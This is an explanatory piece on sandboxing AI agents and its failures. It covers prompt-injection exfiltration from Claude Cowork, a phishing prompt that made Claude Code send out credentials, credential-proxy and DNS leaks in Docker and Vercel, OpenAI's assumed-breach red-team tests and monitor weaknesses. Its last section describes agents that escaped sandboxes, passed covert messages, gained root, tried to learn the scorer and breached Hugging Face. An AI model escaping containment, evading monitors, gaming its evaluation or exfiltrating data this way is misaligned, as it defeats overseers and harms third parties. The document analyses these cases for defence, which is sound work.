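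This also limits the protection from a proxy that Anthropic later added inside the guest. The proxy allows requests to Anthropic's own service only if they carry the right token. It can stop an agent that follows an injected instruction, but it is less dependable against code with root, which could try to disable the proxy or copy the token.

Suppose a user asks Cowork to sort a folder of invoices, and a malicious file leads to hostile code running as root in the guest virtual machine. The code can read, change or destroy the invoices. It can't open the tax records in the next folder, because the host never shared them. To reach them, it would have to break out of the virtual machine or get something on the host to provide them.

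### Leaving less to steal

The damage an attacker can do with root in the guest therefore depends on what the operator has put there. Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's password store, and they never enter the guest. If a program on the host, like the proxy recommended for the file converter, adds them to the guest's requests, hostile code can use them only until someone shuts down the guest, whereas a copied password would keep working elsewhere.

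The guest still needs some credential of its own. Cowork gives it a token that covers one session, has fewer permissions than the user's login and can be revoked separately. Code with root may be able to steal this token and do anything it permits until it expires or someone revokes it.

A credential's permissions aren't always obvious. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a lab test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace used Claude credentials from a developer's machine they had already compromised. A standard key for Anthropic's platform gave access to stored text files as well as the model, and the researchers used those files to pass commands to the agent. Credentials issued through OAuth, a system for granting limited access, could not reach the files. Darktrace's Tim Bazalgette recommends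 OAuth where the platform allows it, and otherwise short-lived, narrowly scoped keys.

A token's narrow scope also offers little protection if the service that issues the token doesn't verify it. According to GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), a software package service in OpenAI's July incident renewed tokens without verifying them, so an agent could turn read-only access into administrator access.

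Cowork can mount a shared folder as read-only, fully writable, or writable without permission to delete. A read-only mount protects the files from changes but not from theft. In the no-delete mode, code might still ruin a file by overwriting its contents. The host has to enforce these modes because root in the guest could override a restriction that only the guest's kernel applied.

The host must also check where a path leads. A shared folder can contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the host approves the path first and follows the link afterwards, the link can give the guest access to files outside the folder. Anthropic therefore follows links before it checks the path. Administrators at business customers can also limit which folders employees may share.

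Destroying the environment after each task removes any hostile program that installed itself there. Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a gVisor container whose files last for only one session. The drawback is that Claude has no permanent workspace there and can't use the files on the user's computer. Destroying the environment also can't recover data that has already left it, and the next environment will have the same flaw if it starts from the same software.

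Anything stored outside the environment survives as well. Anthropic warns that a malicious instruction in an agent's long-term memory, a project's instruction file or a mounted workspace can return each time the agent starts. An operator who destroys the guest but keeps these files may therefore bring the attack back. Destroying the guest also destroys the record of what happened if the only logs were stored there.

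### Moving the agent out of the guest

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran in the guest, including the loop that calls the model and carries out its tool calls. Nothing on the host could exempt a command from the sandbox's restrictions. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get a command to run unsandboxed. SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can't override* argues that an agent should never be able to grant itself authority just because an action would help it finish a task.

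In the first design, Cowork became unusable if the virtual machine failed to start, and Claude could not help the user find the problem. Anthropic then moved the agent loop to the host and left code execution in the guest, so Claude can now keep responding when the virtual machine crashes.

Anthropic says that moving the agent loop from the guest to the host had minimal impact on security, because the virtual machine still controls which files and network connections are available to the code the agent runs. But the loop handles text from untrusted files and tools, and a flaw in that handling could now let an attacker run code on the host with the loop's privileges. In the old design, the attacker's code would have run in the guest. The move also helps security, because code that gains root in the guest can no longer directly rewrite the loop or its record of the conversation.

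Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, add-on programs that give an agent tools such as database access, to the host. They were hard to audit in the guest and could break when the virtual machine was updated, and some needed to work with other programs on the host. Anthropic now treats them like other user-installed software and lets administrators decide which ones to allow. Each server can give the agent a way to act on the host without escaping the sandbox, so the agent may be able to affect more than its single workspace folder.

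### What the security team can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software on employees' computers to watch for signs of an attack. Security teams that evaluated Cowork asked why this software couldn't see inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also prevented the software from inspecting the guest's programs and files. From the host, Cowork looked like one opaque process.

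Administrators can retrieve Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring. The logs also have to be stored where the agent's code can't change them, because code with root in the guest can delete or falsify entries kept there. The host can more reliably record what crosses the sandbox boundary, such as network connections and changes to shared files, but its record won't show everything that happened inside.

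A company may therefore have to choose between a less isolated agent that its existing software can watch and a more isolated one that needs new monitoring. For people who can't judge shell commands, the virtual machine still seems the better choice, because keeping a file out of the agent's reach protects it better than an alert after it has been stolen.

### OpenAI's tests with the host already lost

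OpenAI has tested what happens when the virtual machine also fails. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI had chosen microVMs for its agents' sandboxes because containers share the host's kernel. After its agents escaped a test sandbox in July 2026 and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI also strengthened the layers outside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes network controls designed so that one compromised job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds all the time.

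On 20 September, a research model still got limited internet access through a misconfigured DNS service, which translates names into network addresses. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and sent teams of agents to look for more weaknesses. It described this work on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

The agents used some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, they worked on isolated copies of the company's research infrastructure and processed hundreds of billions of tokens. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents on possible vulnerabilities. They tried to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries and communicate between sandboxes that were supposed to be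 separate.

Some of these were assumed-breach tests, which start with an inner defence already defeated and check whether the outer ones hold. The agent began outside its sandbox, had already bypassed the monitors and had full control of its host machine. It then tried to reach the live internet.

The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of one test in which a firewall between the compromised host and the internet did not fully contain the agent. The firewall allowed a connection to an internal metrics service, and the agent used a weakness in that service to send a request to an address it had chosen.

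In the wider set of tests, agents escaped from virtual machines and found several other routes out. After July, OpenAI kept a few outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services, and that each vulnerability gave them limited internet access. Agents in separate sandboxes also found ways to exchange information without a permitted connection.

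The assumed-breach result doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's August standard, because the agent needed a weakness in the metrics service as well as control of the host. But a second barrier adds little if most of the services that can cross it have exploitable flaws. Even "limited" access can matter, since the September model used its limited access to send questions to a public chatbot.

*After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than a claim that no route existed. It also relies on the monitors, which the assumed-breach tests treated as already defeated. But the agents had far more information than most attackers would, and OpenAI could fix the flaws they found before a model exploited them during training.

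OpenAI patched software, tightened its network restrictions and reported the flaws to the vendors. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company also fixed flaws in several virtual machine programs and added checks for agents that try to work together. After the DNS incident, OpenAI had also added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved names.

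OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them a stored copy of part of the web instead. It resumed training on 1 October. The training systems still have some connections, which staff need to run and monitor them. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* cites former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, who said that physically separating the data centres from the internet would require research teams at sites around the world. He questioned whether the extra security would justify the cost.

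The safety cases that OpenAI uses to decide whether training may proceed now include attack tests by strong models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument about risk and describes the full version as an aspiration. The attacking agents reportedly found fewer flaws as testing went on. That is encouraging, but it may only mean that these models had found most of the flaws they could, and OpenAI expects future models to find more.

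### Noticing in time

A boundary that takes an attacker several hours to cross is useful if someone stops the attack during those hours. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from the Hugging Face incident that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

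Under rules OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors examine the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If a critical security boundary has probably been crossed, the system calls the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the models it watches.

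OpenAI later replayed the recorded July activity through the expanded system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to shut them down. But OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, so the replay is an easier test than an unfamiliar attack.

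In the September incident, the monitors flagged the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued until someone cancelled it by hand about two and a half hours later. The model was only asking a chatbot for help with its task. An agent attacking another company's systems could have done much more in that time.

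The means of stopping an agent must also be out of its reach. A host can shut down a guest without the guest's cooperation, even if the agent has root there. If the agent's code has taken over the host, as in the assumed-breach tests, someone outside that machine must be able to cut it off. People may be too slow to do this, which is why OpenAI called for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves."

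Agents in a cyber evaluation run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, took action against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that the institute then paused its highest-risk evaluations and added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls before resuming most of its work.

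Monitors can also have vulnerabilities. Diario TI, citing Reuters, reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes.

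## How can a sandbox hold and harm still get out?

An AI agent can leak a user's files without escalating its privileges or escaping its sandbox. It has to read some files to be useful, and it usually has to contact at least one outside service, because the language model that directs it runs on another company's servers. An attacker who can misuse these two permissions can send those files out of the sandbox.

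### The right address and the wrong account

Someone outside Anthropic reported a leak of this kind in Claude Cowork. Cowork's virtual machine could contact only the addresses on an allowlist. The list included the address of Anthropic's API, the interface through which programs use its models and other services.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace folder. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic's file storage with the attacker's key. The egress proxy allowed the request because it went to an approved address, so the files arrived in the attacker's account.

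Claude had used only permissions it already had. The user had shared the folder, Cowork needs the API to work, and the API accepted the key because it was genuine. Anthropic had thought of its allowlist as a filter on destinations, but by letting Cowork call the model, it had also let Cowork upload files to any Anthropic account. Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as a grant of capability, because allowing a domain allows every function a program can reach through it.

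The file converter could leak documents in the same way. If its cloud provider serves every customer's storage from one address, a rule that allows that address also lets hostile code copy a contract into the attacker's storage. Some allowlists are much broader. Docker warns that the default allowlist in Docker Sandboxes, its product for running coding agents in microVMs, includes a wildcard for Google's API addresses, which covers many services besides AI.

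Anthropic fixed the leak with a proxy that checks the account as well as the address. The proxy passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks certain headers (labelled fields sent with a web request) that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from somewhere else.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine, despite the risk from code running as root, because its servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. A proxy on the user's computer could make the same check out of reach of root in the virtual machine, if it could identify which virtual machine sent each request.

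### When the user gives the instruction

In the Cowork attack, the instructions came from a stranger's file, so a model or classifier had some chance of detecting that the user had never asked for an upload. A phishing exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 removed that chance. A researcher emailed an employee what looked like an ordinary request from a colleague, with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. Most of the prompt described a routine task, but one setup step was for Claude to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address.

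The employee ran it. Anthropic then repeated the prompt 25 times, and Claude sent out the credentials 24 times. Repeating one prompt doesn't show how often phishing succeeds in general, but the rate is far above the roughly 0.1 per cent success rate for single injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.7 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Anthropic's model-level defences assess an action largely by what the user wants, and here the user had typed the request. Anthropic argues that a human contractor with the same script would have done the same thing. That may be too generous, because sending a credentials file to an unfamiliar address is suspicious no matter who asks. Still, developers sometimes have good reasons to move their own credentials, and a model can't easily detect whether a user has been deceived.

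A file rule blocking Claude from reading the credentials or an egress control refusing the connection would have stopped the theft. Both limits operate outside the model and don't depend on anyone's intentions. Anthropic says Claude Code's built-in sandbox denies network access by default but allows file reads, so its default settings would have provided only the network limit.

The file limit is the safer of the two because the agent can't send out a credential it can't read. If the prompt had told the agent to send the credentials to an attacker's account at an approved service, a rule that checked only addresses would have let them through, as happened in Cowork.

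The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. When staff shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, someone pointed out that some of the company's own agents read messages there. The team added a marker string to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### A key outside the sandbox can still reach an attacker

An agent that manages cloud servers needs credentials, so its developer can't just withhold them. Docker Sandboxes uses a proxy on the host, like the one recommended for the file converter. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that code in the microVM gets only a placeholder, while the proxy matches each outgoing request to a service and adds that service's key.

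The proxy therefore has to determine correctly where each key may go. Developers can install third-party kits, which are packages that set up an agent and declare which services it needs. If a kit doesn't come with Docker Sandboxes, the developer must approve both the credentials it requests and the domains that may receive them.

Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found that Docker recorded these domains but did not enforce them properly. According to *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, later runs checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as Anthropic's or GitHub's, not whether the request was going to an approved domain. If an update to the kit replaced the destination with an attacker's server, the proxy outside the microVM would send the real key there without asking the developer, even though the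 key was safe from code inside the microVM.

The flaw appeared in version 0.43.0 and affected 13 built-in services. Docker fixed it on 30 November 2026 in version 0.55.0, which enforces the approved destinations and treats an approval without a destination as missing. Docker's documentation now describes separate lists of domains for ordinary API keys and for OAuth tokens. Earlier that month, Docker had fixed a similar flaw by no longer inserting custom secrets without a destination.

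An attacker would have needed control of a kit that the developer had already approved. PCQuest reports that the demonstration used a test key for Anthropic's service and that the findings don't confirm widespread exploitation. By default, Docker accepts kits only from Docker Hub, its public registry. This limits where a malicious update can come from, but a developer still has to trust whoever publishes the kit.

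Another Docker flaw closely resembles the Cowork leak. *Docker Sandboxes*, stack.watch's list of the product's published vulnerabilities, gives its date as 8 October. Some services accept credentials in more than one header. Docker's proxy added the user's key but removed an extra credential only if it recognised the value as one of its placeholders. Hostile code could therefore add the attacker's key, and some services would have treated the request, with any data in it, as coming from the attacker's account.

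The October flaw allowed the user's data to reach the attacker's account at a legitimate service, and the November flaw allowed the user's key to reach the attacker's server. To prevent both, a proxy has to check the credential and the destination together and remove every credential it didn't supply.

These checks matter more because Docker's agents run without approval prompts by default. Docker's reason is that "the sandbox itself is the safety boundary." That is reasonable given how rarely people reject dangerous prompts, but without prompts, nobody is there to notice that a familiar kit has started sending a key to a new address.

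The sandbox itself can also fail. Stack.watch had listed 12 Docker Sandboxes vulnerabilities by 12 November. The most severe, from September, let a malicious guest on a Mac read or change any host file that the virtual machine's process could reach. Four of the 12 concerned network traffic or credentials that could get out while the microVM stayed intact, and most of the other eight involved the host's files or programs.

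### What happens to a leaked key

An attacker can use a stolen key almost immediately. Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes an experiment by Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University. They published 300 software packages on public registries without advertising them. The packages contained decoy keys for Amazon's cloud, OpenAI and Anthropic.

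In the first round of 100 packages, bots used more than half of the Amazon keys within a minute and all of them within 15 minutes. The fastest bot took 7.86 seconds. Someone who learns of such a leak from a log will usually be too late to prevent the first use.

Attackers took longer to exploit the OpenAI keys. Bots tested them briefly and then left them alone for weeks, until someone emptied an account in less than a day. Tsouvalas and Nikiforakis suspect that thieves had resold the keys in the meantime. An owner who sees no misuse in the first few days still has to replace the key.

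In the second round, some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys had restricted permissions, and no one used those keys to run a model. This is limited evidence for applying least privilege to an agent's keys, because these bots were looking for any usable key and could move on to a better one. An attacker targeting a particular company may still use a restricted key, for example to read the few files it gives access to.

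### When an approved server passes the data on

Even if a proxy checks the address, account and key, it can miss a leak when the approved server forwards the data. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports a flaw of this kind in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running code in isolated environments. AIR, an AI security startup, made the flaw public on 12 October.

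Vercel's network filter limited the sandbox to approved servers. AIR showed that code in the sandbox could send an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that normally proves a computer's identity. When the server processed the certificate, it sent a request containing information from the sandbox to the attacker's server. The filter didn't block this because the sandbox itself connected only to the approved server.

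The hostile code stayed inside the sandbox and only data got out, though Niv Hoffman, AIR's co-founder, calls this an escape. Whether code or data got out may not matter much to a company that has lost its customer records, but it affects the fix, since a stronger virtual machine would not have helped.

Hoffman said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it did not yet know how to fix the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so the public account of the flaw and Vercel's response came from AIR. Hoffman's team found no sign that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule it out, and the flaw seemed to have existed for a long time.

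Docker Sandboxes had a simpler leak through an intermediary. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), a public vulnerability record from June, Docker's allowlist covered web traffic but not DNS lookups. The sandbox's DNS server forwarded all names to the host for lookup, even those not on the allowlist. Hostile code could hide data in names under a domain the attacker controlled, and ordinary DNS would deliver the lookups to the attacker. OpenAI's September incident also involved a DNS service that reached further than the company had intended.

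A DNS rule is fairly easy to add, because the operator can refuse lookups of names that aren't on the list. The Vercel case is harder, because the operator can't inspect everything an approved server does after it receives a request, and that server may belong to another company. The operator can remove servers the task doesn't need and block the features that cause forwarding, as Anthropic did with certain headers. Any secret left in the sandbox may still get out through a feature nobody has thought of.

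### Evaluations with the internet left open

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents that looked similar from outside but had a different cause. *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, a TechRadar opinion article by a manager at the security company Forescout, describes how Claude models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations and gained unauthorised access to real organisations. The people who configured the tests had left routes to the internet open by mistake, and the models had been told they were in a simulation.

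Cowork and Vercel had network filters that let harmful requests through. In these evaluations, no working filter separated the models from the internet, so the models could reach it without defeating a boundary or disguising a request as a permitted one. A better check on accounts or certificates would not have helped until someone closed the open route.

The false description also weakened the model-level defences, much as the phishing email did. A model told that every target is part of an exercise has less reason to stop when it finds a real company. According to the TechRadar article, the instructions described different boundaries from the ones the technology enforced.

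An operator can find this kind of mistake with a simple test. Before the evaluation starts, a program inside the sandbox can try to connect to an outside address, and the operator can cancel the run if the connection succeeds. This test would not have found the Cowork leak, because the sandbox was supposed to allow connections to Anthropic. A tester would have had to try uploading a file with another account's key to find that leak.

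### Deciding what may leave

An egress rule for an agent should specify which program may send what, to which address, and under whose account. Each condition beyond the address blocks some misuse that a list of addresses alone permits.

The rule can cover particular functions instead of a whole domain. Docker's network policies can match both the domain of a web request and its path, the part of the address after the domain name. If a service uses different paths for different functions, an operator could allow calls to a model and refuse file uploads at the same domain. Such rules need maintenance because a service can add or rename functions. They can also fail when programs read the same address differently. In another of Docker's October flaws, one component treated domain names as case-sensitive and another did not, so a sandbox could receive login tokens that the proxy should have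 hidden.

Permissions can also change as the job proceeds. Installing a kit may require a private software registry credential that the agent never needs. Docker lets a kit declare such a credential for installation only. The proxy stops adding it to requests before the agent starts, unless a credential for the running agent uses the same domain.

An agent in a sandbox can use a key even if the key stays on the host. For example, Docker can give a sandbox access to the developer's SSH keys, which prove the developer's identity to servers. Code in the sandbox can't read or copy the keys, but it can request signatures made with them, and a signature may be all it needs to log in somewhere. The network policy still limits where the code can connect, and the developer can turn off this feature for jobs that don't use it.

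Logs need to be as detailed as the rules. In the November flaw, Docker's policy log recorded only that a connection had been allowed, not that the proxy had added a key. In April, Daytona (2026), which also runs sandboxes, fixed a flaw that exposed the credential of the account that had launched a sandbox. A thief using that credential would have looked like an ordinary customer in the audit logs. Recording which sandbox used each credential, and where, would make such misuse easier to spot, though perhaps only after the data had been stolen.

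No rule about addresses and accounts can fully protect data that an agent may both read and send. A coding agent sends much of what it reads to the model provider as part of its normal work. Checking the content helps only partly, because code can disguise data in many ways. Docker's filter looks for secrets in services' replies and recognises several common encodings, but Docker says it can miss a secret that a service has split across separate fields.

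The operator can instead split the job between linked processes, as Sandlock allows, and restrict what passes between them. If the process that reads private invoices can pass on only totals in a fixed number format, an instruction hidden in an invoice can make it falsify a total or encode a little information in one, but can't make it send out the invoice itself.

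## How far did the same AI agents get from different footholds in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code in four places: their own sandbox, a package service inside OpenAI, a container rented by an unrelated customer of the cloud company Modal, and the machines that process datasets at Hugging Face. In the sandbox, they became root but gained almost nothing from it. At Hugging Face, they started in one minor program and gained administrative access in under 13 hours to several clusters, which are groups of machines that Kubernetes runs as one system.

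Closely related agents did all this within two weeks, so the incident shows how much an attacker's progress depends on the foothold, the first place where the attacker can run code or use a stolen credential. The comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the agents learned as they went and carried stolen credentials from one place to the next.

### Agents with impossible tasks

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, led its development, according to *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* (Hatagale, 2026). Each task names a program and a flaw in it, and the agent has to turn the flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products.

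Some of the tasks are probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents that couldn't solve their task looked for a way to cheat. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

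OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other. After six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had nonetheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. So when one agent stole a credential, it was soon available to hundreds.

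Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the stored solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

### A short timeline

All times are in UTC.

- 26 May: Agents first reached the internet through OpenAI's package service.
- 26 June: Agents gained administrator access to the service.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert, but OpenAI let the evaluation continue.
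- 4–6 July: The service failed under the agents' activity. OpenAI discovered the compromise and rebuilt the service.
- 8 July: Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service.
- 9 July: Agents became root in the sandbox's parent virtual machine and in the Modal container.
- 11 July: Hugging Face's systems disclosed credentials at 04:38 and first ran the agents' code at 16:07.
- 13 July: The intrusion ended after Hugging Face cut the agents' network access.
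- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it.
- 19 July: Agents took over a cluster inside OpenAI.
- 20 July: OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack, and it said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion almost by accident. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. Three days later, it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because the intruder had used them.

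The evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) is the victim's own timeline. Extracts in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) explain that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by recovering the agents' logs from the Modal container and matching them with its own platform's records. However, it relied on OpenAI's account of the escape from OpenAI's sandbox. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also contributed to Hugging Face's review, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

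Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 agent transcripts, nearly all from 7 July or later. They did not set out to check OpenAI's report, and they excluded the takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. OpenAI is therefore the only source for the June alert, the July repairs and that takeover, though much of what it reported about them is unflattering to the company.

### Root in the sandbox's virtual machine

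OpenAI gave each test run its own container and controlled the network separately. The agents needed software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. The agents downloaded packages from Artifactory, which fetched them from public registries and kept copies.

This kept the agents from contacting the registries directly. But Artifactory had to reach the internet itself, and many sandboxes shared it. An agent that could make Artifactory fetch an address the agent chose could reach the internet even though its own sandbox was still intact. Agents first did this on 26 May.

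A month later, the agents took over Artifactory. Many workloads used the same Artifactory credential, and on 26 June agents used the flaw in token renewal to turn it into an administrator's credential. They created administrator accounts for themselves, and by 29 June they were running commands inside Artifactory.

OpenAI had a chance to stop this on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected a program scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other systems, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert look harmless, but taking over a shared service was not part of the test. An internal team had already noticed messages between agents and forbidden internet access around 26 May.

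The run continued for another week, until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July. While restoring it, engineers found an administrator account and add-on programs that no one at OpenAI had authorised. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages.

Over the next two days, OpenAI rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials. It removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the faulty token functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the company also deleted the agents' messages. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

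Just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came back, an agent used it to open a public web page. The repairs had seemed to work at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed on 6 July.

The repairs had closed the known route from the shared credential to an administrator account. But sandboxes could still contact Artifactory, which could still contact the internet, so one more unknown flaw was enough to connect the sandboxes to the internet. Removing the shared credential didn't stop the messages either, because the agents found a part of Artifactory that required no login. They created folders there and used the folder names as messages.

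OpenAI had also restarted the search for flaws. Wijk and colleagues report that the new experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, so even a discovery that few of them could make was likely. Some of those agents used the internal research model. OpenAI had trained it while the earlier message board and internet route were open, and deleting the old messages couldn't undo that training. In its later review, OpenAI found that this kind of probing for flaws became more common during one of the training runs behind the model.

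On 9 July, an agent using the research model became root in the virtual machine that contained its sandbox. A second agent did the same later that night and then tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls still blocked it, so the agent used Artifactory to get around them.

Becoming root made almost no difference to what the agent could reach. The day before, other agents had reached the internet through the same service without root in the virtual machine. The network controls blocked the direct connection but made an exception for Artifactory, which was connected to the internet. A package store with no outside connection would have closed that route, which a stronger virtual machine would not have done, but the agents could then have installed only what someone had put there in advance.

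### Root in the package service's own container

Artifactory's own container was a much better foothold. On 13 July, agents used another unknown flaw to run code there again and stole the key Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials.

On 19 July, agents with access to this container noticed that the host machine was running a Linux kernel with a recently published flaw, and they used it to become root on the host. This one flaw got them out of the container and onto a machine connected to the rest of the cluster, whereas a root agent in the sandbox had still faced a separate network control.

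The agents became administrators of the cluster the same day. According to Willison, some service accounts had more permissions than they needed, which helped the agents spread. The agents also read 956 secrets from a cloud store and created public network entry points to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

In a separate run that day, agents based on another unreleased model didn't need to break into Artifactory, because earlier agents had left the stolen signing key, and what was needed to use it, in a part of the service that anyone inside could read. The new agents used these to make themselves a valid administrator credential, which shows that deleting an attacker's account does little while a stolen signing key still works.

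This time responders acted on an alert, but slowly. OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual requests at 12:03, the agents became root on the machine at 15:59, and responders began to stop the runs at 17:37. OpenAI says that none of this affected customer data or contributed to the attack on Hugging Face.

### A container at Modal that held

Once on the internet, the agents needed somewhere to work from. They found a public application that compiled and ran code for CyberGym, an older hacking benchmark. A Modal customer had put it online without requiring a login. It was built to run other people's code, so the agents could run their own without any unusual trick. They soon became root in the customer's container.

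Hugging Face and OpenAI disagree about when the agents first gained root access. Hugging Face's timeline puts the first commands run as root at 04:01 on 9 July, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze. OpenAI puts the first confirmed root access at 11:34. In both accounts, the container became the agents' base.

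The agents controlled everything in one customer's container on Modal, but Modal's isolation appears to have kept them out of its infrastructure and away from other customers. OpenAI quotes Modal's own assessment that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way."

The companies the agents attacked from there had no such protection. The container could contact the internet, and the agents used it to send requests with leaked credentials, forward traffic and publish stolen data. A limit on outgoing connections could have prevented this, and a program that tests code samples probably has little need to contact arbitrary addresses. Modal can't impose such a limit on all its customers, since many need the internet. The customer could have set one, but had less reason to because it would mostly have protected other companies.

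The agents gained another foothold without code execution by using a leaked password to access an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1. They used the account to store stolen credentials and attack programs. OpenAI found no sign that they affected the company's systems beyond this account.

At first, the Modal container had no direct network path to Hugging Face's clusters, so the agents had to send their attacks through Hugging Face's public upload features and collect the results from public datasets. On 12 July, they used a stolen key to add the container to Hugging Face's virtual private network, which connects the company's own machines. Anyone with the right key could add a machine to this network. Once the container had joined, the agents could download source code that network rules had kept from outsiders.

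### Stolen credentials before any code ran

Hugging Face shows previews of the datasets on its site. Programs called workers produce these previews by opening files that strangers have uploaded, much as the file converter does. On 10 July, an agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. The credentials allowed it to upload files.

Hatagale describes an early, failed attempt in which the agent tried to make a worker contact the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives machines their credentials. Hugging Face's rule limiting which remote addresses a dataset could refer to blocked the request. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that referred to files on the worker itself, which the rule didn't cover. The worker read its own settings, which included keys for production systems, and returned them as if they were part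 of the dataset.

By this point the agent had gained privileges without running any hostile code on Hugging Face's machines, so a defence that watches only for unfamiliar programs would have detected nothing. A stronger sandbox around the worker wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because programs are normally allowed to read their own settings. The keys would have been safer outside the worker, as with the file converter's cloud credential. The keys were on the agents' message board twenty-six minutes after the disclosure.

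The agents ran their first command on a worker eleven and a half hours later, through a second flaw in how workers processed a dataset's settings. By OpenAI's count, they eventually ran code on 41 workers.

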